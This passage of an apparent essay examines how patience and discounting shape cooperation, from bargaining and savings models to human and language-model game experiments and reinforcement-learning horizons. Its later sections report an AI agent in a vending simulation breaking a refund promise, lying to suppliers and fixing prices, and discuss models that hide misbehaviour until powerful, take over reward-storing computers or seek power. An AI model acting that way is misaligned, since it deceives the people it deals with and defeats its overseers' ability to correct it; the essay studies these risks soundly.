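| 0.9 | 52.6% | 47.4% |
| 0.99 | 9.2% | 8.3% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Between equally patient players, the only advantage comes from proposing first, and it is small. Against an opponent with a δ of 0.99, a player with a δ of 0.9 gets less than a tenth of the pie. The players divide the pie roughly in proportion to their effective horizons, which are 10 and 100 periods. They agree at once and lose nothing to delay, but the patient player gets the larger share because waiting would hurt it less. Rubinstein's result is more extreme when each period of delay instead takes a fixed amount from each player. The player who loses less per period then gets the whole pie if it proposes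 first.

People don't bargain exactly like this. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that fairness and learning also affected the outcome. A machine might care about fairness too, but that would be a separate part of its goals, not a result of its patience.

### How wealth passes to the patient

A patient agent can also end up richer than impatient ones without cheating anyone or driving a hard bargain. At the end of his paper on saving, Ramsey considered a society of families that last forever and discount the future at different rates. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate gain by saving, so they spend less now and more later, while those whose discount rate is above it use up their savings and then borrow as much as they can. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty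 enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Suppose the interest rate stays at 5 per cent, and that doubling a family's spending halves the value it gets from an extra pound. A family's best plan is then to multiply its spending by 1.05δ each year. A family with a δ of 0.97 increases its spending by about 1.9 per cent a year, while one with a δ of 0.93 reduces it by about 2.4 per cent. If both start at the same level, after fifty years the patient family is spending about eight times as much as the other.

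Robert Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture. (He is not the Gary Becker who modelled how people become patient.) He showed that if households can't borrow, only one state of the economy can continue unchanged. In that state, the single most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages. The return on capital, after wear and tear, equals that household's discount rate, so the household has no reason to save more or less. The return is too low to make saving worthwhile for everyone else.

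Becker's proof didn't show that the economy would reach this state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, explain that in models that divide time into separate periods, as Becker's did, wealth can keep shifting between households or even follow a chaotic path. In one example, the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger returned to Ramsey's original assumption that time is continuous, and proved that the most patient household always owns everything after some finite time. A household with a discount rate of 3.00 per cent would end up owning everything even if the next most patient household's rate were 3.01 per cent, though it might take a very long time.

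The impatient households do even worse if they can borrow freely. According to Mitra and Sorger, Truman Bewley found in 1982 that in this case all but the most patient household eventually consume nothing, because they have already spent their future income.

Real families are less predictable than the households in these models. Their members die, divide their estates, pay taxes and make bad investments, all of which slow or reverse the concentration of wealth. An AI system that invested well and never died might fit the models' assumptions better. Every transaction in the models is voluntary, and the impatient households get what they prefer at the time, so patience can lead to extreme inequality even when everybody keeps their agreements.

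Growing wealth can also weaken the incentive to cooperate. The repeated prisoner's dilemma assumes fixed payoffs, but a player that has accumulated most of the capital may no longer need its partner much. If its payoff without cooperation rises from 1 to 1.9, it needs a δ of 0.91 instead of 0.5 to keep cooperating, and if the payoff rises above 2, cooperation isn't worthwhile however patient it is. A patient player that expects to become stronger may therefore cooperate only until it does, and a partner that expects this may have reason to act first.

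## Experiments: whether smarter and more patient players cooperate

Researchers can't easily change people's discount factors (δ), but they can set the chance that a game continues after each round. If that chance is three in four, a self-interested player should behave like someone with a δ of 0.75.

### How the chance of another round changes cooperation

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students in Los Angeles play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Some games lasted one round. In others, a die roll gave a one in two or three in four chance of another round with the same partner. After a few practice games, students cooperated in 9 per cent of their choices when there was no second round, 27 per cent when the chance was one in two, and about 38 per cent when it was three in four.

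A game with a three in four chance of continuing lasts four rounds on average, so people might have cooperated more only because the game was longer. To check this, Dal Bó had other students play games they knew would last exactly four rounds. In the first round, 35 per cent of them cooperated, compared with 46 per cent of those whose game's length depended on the die. In the fourth round, the figures were 11 and 35 per cent.

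Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points in the first set and 75 in the second, mutual cheating paid 35 and 45, and cheating a cooperator paid 100 in both. Players can therefore sustain cooperation only if δ, the chance of another round, is at least 0.54 with the first set and 0.45 with the second. When the chance was one in two, above only the second threshold, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. The students cooperated more when cooperation could be sustained, but most still didn't sustain it.

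People seem to learn this response. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data on 2,415 people from 15 papers and estimated how many would cooperate in the first round of a game, for one fixed set of payoffs.

| Repeated games played | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% chance | 89.5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners cooperated about as often in a game that would probably end at once as in one that would probably continue. By their fifteenth game, people were four times as likely to cooperate in the game that would probably continue. Cooperation still depended heavily on the payoffs, ranging from 30 to 86 per cent at the start of the seventh game when there was a seven in eight chance of another round.

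### Intelligence in repeated games

If people have to learn when cooperation benefits them, intelligent people might learn it faster. In 2008, the economist Garett Jones looked for this pattern by combining repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments from many American universities. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, an American admissions test, according to the abstract quoted in a LessWrong post, *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*.

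Jones compared universities, not individual students, so any other difference between selective and less selective universities could explain the result. Readers of the post suggested that students might learn to cooperate in the same environments that help them do well on tests. They also pointed out that all the data came from one country.

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) measured the intelligence of the players themselves. Their experiments involved 792 people, nearly all of them students who had never taken a course in game theory. In the main experiment, students took a pattern-completion test and came back two days later to play repeated games for 45 minutes. The researchers put high scorers in one group and low scorers in another, without telling them why.

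In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 48 units each if both cooperated and 25 each if both cheated. If only one cheated, the cheater earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, the chance of another was three in four. High scorers and low scorers cooperated about equally often in the first few games. The high scorers' cooperation rate then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent, while the low scorers stayed at about 40 per cent and earned less.

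The researchers also ran sessions that mixed high and low scorers. Cooperation was about 14 per cent lower in the low scorers' own sessions than in the mixed ones, so each player earned about 3.5 units less a round. High scorers did no better among themselves than in mixed sessions. In the mixed sessions, the earnings of high and low scorers converged over time, so the high scorers don't seem to have exploited the others.

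### Why the groups diverged

When Proto and colleagues asked players afterwards why they had cooperated, high and low scorers were about equally likely to agree that they did so because it was right or because it felt nice. The two groups also made similar choices at the start, so high scorers weren't simply nicer. The difference came from what happened later in the game.

The researchers attribute the result to low scorers making more mistakes in carrying out a strategy. Psychologists call it "goal neglect" when people fail to apply a rule they know and can even state. In the prisoner's dilemma, low scorers were more likely to cheat immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. This gained them 2 units but risked the 23 extra units that cooperation paid in each later round. Both groups usually cheated back after a partner cheated, and the high scorers may have done so slightly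 more reliably.

Small differences in how often players make mistakes add up over repeated rounds. If each player in a pair makes a mistake in 2 per cent of rounds, the chance that they get through four rounds without one is 0.98⁸, or 85 per cent. If each makes a mistake in 10 per cent of rounds, the chance is only 43 per cent, and every mistake may start a run of retaliation.

Proto and colleagues tested this explanation with games that offered no quick gain from breaking an agreement. In the stag hunt, two players get 48 each if both choose the cooperative option, and a player who abandons it gets 25, so breaking the agreement brings an immediate loss. Both groups soon started cooperating and kept doing so. In another game, players did best by taking turns to receive the larger share. High scorers started doing this slightly sooner, but pairs in both groups rarely deviated once they had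 started. In a fourth game, a player could gain 4 units at once by breaking a compromise, and the gap between the groups returned.

The gap mostly disappeared when the researchers reduced the chance of another round from three in four to one in two. Cooperation was then low in both groups, except in one session of high scorers. High intelligence therefore doesn't always make people cooperate.

The usual threshold can't explain this collapse, because with these payoffs it is only 0.08 (2/25), so cooperation was still an equilibrium at a δ of 0.5. But players needed more confidence that their partner would cooperate. At a δ of 0.75, someone choosing between grim trigger and always cheating should choose grim trigger if there is at least a 16 per cent chance that the partner is playing it too. At a δ of 0.5, that chance must be at least 38 per cent.

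Mistakes should also be more common when δ is lower. In the researchers' model, the chance of choosing the worse of two options is 1/(1 + e^(λd)), where d is the difference in their values and λ is higher for more intelligent players. Against a partner playing grim trigger, cooperating is worth 67 units more than cheating when δ is 0.75, but only 21 more when δ is 0.5. The table shows the chance of a mistake in each round for two illustrative values of λ.

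| Player | δ = 0.75 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Less able (λ = 0.05) | 3.4% | 26% |
| More able (λ = 0.1) | 0.1% | 11% |

With a short future, even the more able player makes enough mistakes to put most agreements at risk.

These players didn't know how intelligent their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that revealing this reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because more intelligent players trusted partners less if they were less intelligent. In one version of the turn-taking game, more intelligent players tried to force the outcome they preferred. Cooperation in the mixed sessions may therefore have depended partly on players not knowing their partners' intelligence.

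### Games with no future

If intelligence helps people see when cooperation benefits them, it should also help them see when it doesn't. In *Intelligent People Defect More in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Kanazawa and Fontaine, 2013), 68 people, mostly students in London, played a single anonymous round. Of those with above-median intelligence, 37 per cent cooperated, compared with 53 per cent of the rest. Defectors had an average estimated IQ of 123, compared with 117 for cooperators.

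The evidence is weak. With so few people, a gap of 16 percentage points between the two halves could easily arise by chance. The link was statistically significant when the researchers used each person's full score, but it came from the lower half of the sample. Within the upper half, intelligence had no significant effect.

Kanazawa and Fontaine also found that cooperation rose from 35 to 56 per cent when students made their choice in front of a video of another player. They think the human brain evolved among people who could see and remember what others did, and that intelligent people are better at recognising that an anonymous experiment is different. The video's effect looked larger among less intelligent students, but the difference was not statistically significant.

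By contrast, in the study of truck drivers described earlier, where players took turns, more intelligent drivers cooperated more when they moved first. When they moved second, they gave more to partners who had been generous and less to those who hadn't. Kanazawa and Fontaine also cite a study of Chinese children in which intelligence made no difference to behaviour in three simple games about sharing. Intelligence doesn't consistently make people more or less generous in games of this kind, so its effect in repeated games is easier to attribute to strategy.

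### Patience or strategic skill

None of the experiments on intelligence shows that patience was responsible for the results. A laboratory game lasts about an hour, and even a person with a δ of 0.5 per year would value a reward only about 0.001 per cent less if it came ten minutes later. Players also usually collect all their money at the end, so they have no reason to prefer points from an early round. When a low scorer gives up a valuable partnership for 2 units, this is as-if discounting, because the later units would have been paid at the same time.

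People's own patience could still matter indirectly. In *Patience is a virtue*, Curry, Price and Price (2008) found that people with lower discount rates, meaning more patient people, contributed more in a public-good game, in which players decide how much of their own money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group. Patient people may have learned in everyday life that helping others benefits them later, and kept the habit in the laboratory. The correlation could also have another cause, such as intelligence, which tends to go with patience.

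Repeated-game experiments don't reliably link patience or intelligence to cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette cite one study that found no correlation between patience and cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At the time of their survey, they saw no robust evidence that patience or intelligence systematically affected cooperation when cooperation was an equilibrium. The main evidence for intelligence then was an early version of the experiment by Proto and colleagues, and the later version provides considerably stronger evidence.

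There is better evidence that people cooperate for strategic reasons. In one study that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, most players said their main reason for cooperating was to earn the most points in the long run. In another, players could make one choice that applied if the current round was the last and a different one that applied if it wasn't. They cooperated less in the last round, and few did so even when they knew their partner was cooperating. If people had cooperated mainly out of kindness or gratitude, they should have cared less whether the game was ending.

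*Discounting and Reciprocity in an Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stephens, McLinn and Stevens, 2002) tested discounting more directly by having captive blue jays play for food. Some jays faced a partner that played tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying the jay's last move. Others faced a partner that always cheated. In some sessions the jays got their food after each round, and in others it collected in a transparent box for several rounds before they received it.

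The jays kept cooperating at a high rate only when the food collected in the box and the partner followed tit-for-tat, and cooperation declined in every other combination. When a jay eats after each round, it gains from cheating immediately, while the partner's retaliation reduces a later meal. With the box, the gain and the loss arrive together, so a preference for immediate food no longer favours cheating.

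This is good evidence that discounting can destroy cooperation, at least in one species, and that reducing its influence isn't enough if the partner doesn't reciprocate. The experiment removed the conflict between sooner and later rewards, much as paying people at the end of a session does, without making the jays more intelligent or more patient in general. Since people still fail to cooperate when they are paid that way, impatience can't be the only reason.

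### Language models and the length of the game

Language models can play the same games in text. In an early test, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. If its partner cheated in the first round and cooperated after that, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again in round three.

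GPT-4 seemed to understand its partner. When told in advance that the partner would cheat once and then cooperate, it cheated in every round, which earned it the most points. The game also had a known end, so in standard theory a selfish player should always cheat. GPT-4's unforgiving play was therefore not necessarily short-sighted.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, removed the known last round and varied the chance that the game would stop after each round. They ran tournaments in which models played one another and ten simple programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. A player scored 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual cheating, and 5 for cheating a cooperator, so cooperation needed a δ of at least 0.5. The researchers told each model to maximise its score. The table shows how often two models from Google and two from OpenAI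 cooperated.

| Chance of ending (equivalent δ) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (0.90) | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% (0.75) | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
| 75% (0.25) | not tested | 2% | not tested | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved as the theory recommends. It cooperated more than its weaker predecessor in long games and almost stopped cooperating when games were too short to support cooperation. GPT-4o mini was more capable than GPT-3.5 but hardly responded to the length of the game, and it cooperated most in the shortest games, where cooperation made the least sense. After each stage, the researchers replaced low-scoring players with copies of high-scoring ones, and in the shortest games no GPT-4o mini players were left by the third stage.

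The researchers ran each tournament only once, and games with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round lasted about 1.3 rounds, so that row mostly records opening moves. These problems can't explain a difference as large as that between 2 and 96 per cent. It shows that one model can follow the logic of repeated games closely while another from the same period ignores it.

Most language models may ignore whether they will play the same partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56 per cent of their decisions when they kept the same partner and 29 per cent when partners changed. Cheating is safer with a changing partner, because the victim has less chance to retaliate. Most of the language models in the study cooperated about as often with changing partners as with fixed ones, or more often. Qwen cooperated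 in every round of both versions. Google's Gemma had the largest drop, from 93 per cent with fixed partners to 88 per cent with changing ones.

### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether reasoning before answering changes how models treat others. They ran a single-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times to compare models from four companies with versions designed to reason.

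| Company | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 95% | 16% |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 96% | 3% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 3% | 0% |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 100% | 96% |

Some of these pairs differ in more than reasoning, since o1 had different training from GPT-4o. So Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone, in a public-good game with four players. Each player could keep its points or put them into a fund, which the researchers doubled and shared equally. A player got back only half of its own contribution, but if all four put in everything, they all doubled their points. GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 33 per cent when it first reasoned through 15 steps.

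A selfish player should keep the points in a single round, so these results resemble those of Kanazawa and Fontaine. They don't show that reasoning prevents cooperation when cooperating is in a player's interest. Li and Shirado's second experiment, in which groups of four models played ten rounds of the public-good game, comes closer to testing that. Groups of only GPT-4o kept cooperating at a very high rate and earned an average of 3,932 points. Groups of only o1 cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned an average of 740. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than GPT-4o did, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall.

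Li and Shirado didn't tell the models that there would be ten rounds, only that "future interactions are uncertain", partly to keep them from reproducing material about repeated games from their training data. A model that treated each round as the last could reasonably have kept its points. Even so, o1 never reached an arrangement that would have made every member of its group much better off, while high-scoring students in Proto's experiment did.

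### Newer models

The largest comparison so far does not clearly show whether more capable models cooperate more. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, most lasting ten rounds with a known end. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in games that tested coordination or strategic reasoning.

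The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than the model's size, generation or whether it could reason did. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent over roughly the same period. Within a company, larger models sometimes cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time and its larger models about 70 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached 48 per cent. This comparison is rough because most of the larger models played only against fixed programs, and played each game only once against each program.

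The last round helps separate strategy from other motives. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time in the last round of such games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten, as a player would if it cooperated only to keep its partner cooperating. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in round ten. Some of its opponents always cheated, and throughout the games it rarely cooperated with a partner that had just cheated, so in the last round it probably still cooperated with most partners that had just cooperated.

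Patience can't explain Claude's cooperation in the last round, because no later rounds remained. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, and notes that its written reasoning mentioned fairness even in the last round. But Claude may instead have failed to apply the argument about the last round, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

More information about the past can also reduce cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, answering without reasoning, in the prisoner's dilemma. The model cooperated in 99 per cent of rounds when it could see one previous round, and in 25 per cent when it could see 80. A longer history should help a player recognise a reliable partner, but it also includes old betrayals. Three other models cooperated almost every time, however many previous rounds they could see.

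One of those three was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In Affonso's experiment, it cooperated only 14 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated, and 22 per cent after its partner had cheated. A model that always cooperates in one study and seldom in another may not have a stable strategy, so its cooperation rate in one experiment is a poor guide to how it would behave elsewhere.

Models also tend towards extremes. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compares models' cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma with a human range of 20 to 50 per cent. Every model either cooperated far more than people do or not at all. A much simpler program, which only repeats choices that have worked before, cooperated in 42 per cent of rounds.

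## How training sets an AI system's planning horizon

In the games just described, researchers decided how many rounds there would be. Developers similarly choose how far ahead an AI system's rewards extend during training. That choice may affect how patient the trained system is, regardless of how capable it is.

### Discount factors and episodes

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries an action and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers first used reinforcement learning mainly for games and robots, and now also use it to teach language models to write code and solve mathematical problems.

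Two settings limit which rewards count. One is the discount factor, which AI researchers usually write as γ but which is the same quantity as δ. The other is the length of an episode, a self-contained attempt at a task after which the agent starts afresh. If an episode lasts until step T, the algorithm credits an action at step 0 with this sum:

r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + … + δ^T r_T

Anything that happens after step T adds nothing, however large δ is.

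While training agents to play the video game Dota 2 in 2018, OpenAI raised the discount factor, δ, from 0.998 to 0.9997 per step. The agents took about 7.5 steps a second, so the delay at which a reward lost half its weight rose from 46 seconds to about five minutes. Matches lasted around 45 minutes, so even at the higher setting, a reward at the end of a match had only 0.2 per cent of its full weight at the start.

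Developers of language models often set δ to 1 and give a single reward at the end of the episode, for instance if a program passes its tests. An action's consequences then count in full until the episode ends and not at all afterwards, as with the "constant horizon" agent described earlier.

### Whether an agent's aims stay within the episode

These settings determine which behaviour training reinforces, but they don't directly determine what the agent will want. Suppose developers train coding agents on tasks that last an hour, and reward an agent if its program passes a set of tests. Agents with very different aims could all do well:

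- An agent that wants to pass the tests will write a program that passes.
- An agent that wants its users to have reliable software for years will usually pass too, because reliable programs tend to pass tests.
- An agent that wants to control a large amount of computing power in ten years may pass because it expects developers to retrain or discard agents that fail.

Training compares only what the agents do within the hour, so it can't distinguish between these aims if they lead to the same actions. The difference may appear after release, when a shortcut would pass today's tests but make the program fail in six months. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls an aim that extends past the end of the episode a beyond-episode goal.

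Training discourages long-term goals when pursuing them reduces the agent's reward. For example, an agent with an hour to write a program may not finish if it spends half that time writing instructions for future programmers. How strongly training favours short-term aims therefore depends on how often pursuing long-term goals reduces reward.

Sometimes the training method rewards effects beyond the intended limit. David Krueger and colleagues tested this in 2020 with simple agents in a kind of prisoner's dilemma against their own future selves. Cooperating lowered an agent's reward at the current step and raised it at the next. The agents had a δ of 0, so they should have learned not to cooperate. But many learned to cooperate under population-based training, which repeatedly replaces low-scoring agents with copies of high-scoring ones. Agents that had helped their future selves had collected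 more reward by the time the algorithm compared them.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argue that short-term training won't reliably produce long-term aims. They imagine an AI that writes code and also writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, giving up, say, 0.5 units of reward to gain an extra 0.5 on each of the next ten tasks. An agent that maximised its total reward would do this, but training that scores each task separately counts only the loss of 0.5.

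Their other example is the language model GPT-3, which learned to predict the next word of human writing. If its goal were to predict as many words as possible, it could repeat "blah" endlessly, because after a few repetitions the next word would be obvious. It doesn't do this, but it learned from text that people had written, so its training gave it no experience of its own output making later predictions easier. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does experience the results of its own actions, at least within an episode.

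Replying to readers on LessWrong as benedelman, Edelman adds that an agent that simply wants to do the task should usually score better than one with a distant aim. The agent with the distant aim has to work out in each episode that scoring well will serve that aim, while the other can learn how to do the task from its experience over many episodes. Edelman also thinks that predictions about which aims training favours, including his own, are more likely than not to be far from correct.

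Neither side has shown what usually happens. Edelman's argument is strongest for a simple agent that starts with no goals or knowledge. Before reinforcement learning begins, a language model has been trained on a vast amount of text about people with long-term aims, and it can infer with very little reasoning that doing well in training might help it later.

### How long a task AI systems can finish

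The best-known measurements of long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
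2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. Researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The length at which this chance is 50 per cent is the agent's task horizon.

By this measure, GPT-5 had a task horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Later that year Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and in early 2026 Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The Opus 4.6 figure was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because too few tasks were hard enough for the newest models. Also, when METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more.

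METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

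The models did worse on tasks where success was a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity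 of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Everyday research is messier than these tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of the jobs that involved writing code to run finished models.

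In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that such data contradict popular forecasts. He cites a projection based on benchmarks, in which the best models in September could finish 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. The figures from inside OpenAI and Google imply only about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of this gap may come from researchers giving agents tasks that turn out to be impossible, or describing tasks poorly. But a company that wants agents to take over its research needs them to cope with poor descriptions.

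### Running a simulated business

Running a business is a different test, because early decisions about stock and prices affect profits months later. In Vending-Bench, from the company Andon Labs, a language model runs a simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500, orders goods by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee.

In the first version, released in 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But its results varied widely between runs. Models assumed that orders had arrived when they hadn't, forgot orders, or became stuck on irrelevant problems. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, found that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account, and tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. These breakdowns didn't tend to happen when the model's memory filled up, so running out of memory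 probably didn't cause them.

The second version lasts a simulated year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimated at the time that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. The model stayed on task, but it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, falsely told suppliers that it bought only from them, and agreed on prices with competitors. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance after one year.

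### What long tasks show about patience

An agent that completes a week's work must make some sacrifices early in the task for the sake of the result, so it acts patiently in that limited sense. But the task may take the agent less than a week, because METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and AI agents typically work several times faster. An agent five times as fast as a person would finish a 40-hour task in eight hours.

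The agent also doesn't need to care about anything after the task. Claude's refusal to pay the refund would be short-sighted for a business that needed its customers' trust for decades, but it could make sense for an agent whose instructions gave no value to anything after the year ended, even if the agent valued the last day as much as the first.

Failures are equally hard to interpret. The model that emailed the FBI had misunderstood its situation, and a more patient model with the same misunderstanding would have done no better. Task horizons have grown from minutes to a week, while the interest rates implied by models' choices about money have shown no consistent trend. Those choices may not reflect the models' own preferences, however.

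### What could make horizons longer

Customers and developers want AI systems that can take on long projects. OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" able to do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. An agent in charge of a year-long project must take account of the whole year, so developers may train it with longer episodes or later rewards. This is a good reason to expect planning horizons of months or years, but it is little evidence about whether the agent will care what happens after the project ends.

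Ajeya Cotra argued in 2022 that punishing visible misbehaviour could select for patience. Suppose training could produce 100 different models. Sixty cheat as soon as they can, 30 are honest, and 10 behave well until they are powerful enough to cheat safely. If developers detect and remove the 60, the proportion of patient cheaters rises from 10 to 25 per cent, and these remaining cheaters are much harder to find because they still behave well.

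The same punishment raises the proportion of honest models from 30 to 75 per cent if the 60 impatient cheaters are discarded. Real training alters a model's parameters instead of discarding the model, so whether the punishment makes matters better or worse depends on how those 60 change. If it is easier to teach an impatient cheater to wait than to make it honest, most of the 60 will end up in the dangerous group. Nobody has reliably estimated which change is easier.

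Cotra also pointed out that developers may revise rewards. Suppose an agent receives a high reward an hour after finishing some work, and a month later the developers discover that the agent hid a mistake. They will lower the reward and retrain the agent. If they do this regularly, training favours actions that still look good after the last revision, however short the original episode was. An agent that understands this will accept a low reward now if it expects a higher one later. It might also gain by taking control of the computers that store the rewards.

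A critic of Cotra's argument accepted that revised rewards would make models value later outcomes, but thought those outcomes might be harmless. For example, a model that learned to make people smile might come to care about their long-term happiness. Cotra's argument therefore requires the model to have a goal that conflicts with what people want, as well as patience.

Some LessWrong contributors argue more generally that planning for the distant future is hard to separate from caring about it. They accept that an agent could understand the distant future without caring about it, as the orthogonality thesis allows. But they expect that most programs able to think well about the distant future would also try to influence it, and they think nobody knows how to build one that wouldn't. On this view, training with a short-term reward doesn't guarantee an agent with short-term goals.

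The experiment with Qwen3-32B described earlier gives this idea slight support, since a moderate push towards long-term answers also improved the model's travel plans. But historians and climate scientists think skilfully about periods far outside their own lives, and they don't all discount less than other people. A language model can likewise describe the next century when asked, then help with a recipe.

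### The case that short horizons are enough

Barak and Edelman doubt that these pressures would let long-horizon systems dominate. They accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields, and that someone may build a system with long-term goals. But they argue that such a system would have to compete with people who use powerful short-horizon AI, and that its longer horizon would give it little advantage.

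Their main reason is that events further in the future are harder to predict. A sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days much better than a simple one, but months ahead both do little better than the historical average. If business and politics work similarly, extra intelligence is most useful over intermediate time horizons. A company run by a person with AI engineers could then compete with one run entirely by AI.

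Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who later became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Doctors had scored 1.2 above average, although they earned only a third as much as the executives. If intelligence were the key to long-term strategy, Barak and Edelman would expect companies to choose leaders from the very top scorers. But boards also choose executives for their contacts, ambition and experience, and the scores don't show how much better a company would do under a far more intelligent leader. Edelman later agreed that this argument might be the weakest part of the essay.

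They also argue that long-horizon training is inefficient. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an untrained agent will get through 100 steps 37 per cent of the time but 1,000 steps only 0.004 per cent of the time, so on the longer task it would almost never receive a reward to learn from. Intermediate rewards and training that starts with easier tasks can reduce this problem, and task horizons have grown since the essay appeared in 2022, so it hasn't stopped progress. But METR's results on judgement fit the argument better, because reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

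Barak and Edelman suggest that engineers might extract short-horizon parts from a long-horizon system and get most of its benefits with less risk. Edelman has since said that doing this is more likely than not to be extremely hard.

One reader objected that a small average advantage isn't reassuring, because an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that people can't match. Another pointed out that scientists and engineers, whom the essay treats as having short-term goals, often follow research programmes for decades. Both objections have some force. The essay gives good reasons to think that useful AI needn't always have long-term goals, but weaker reasons to think that a system with such goals would be harmless.

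### How much patience power-seeking requires

Many arguments about the dangers of AI include the claim that power is useful for almost any goal. Carlsmith points out that this is true only if an AI's goals leave enough time to gain power and use it, a condition he calls an adequate temporal horizon. An AI that cares only about bringing someone coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from taking over the world if that took longer.

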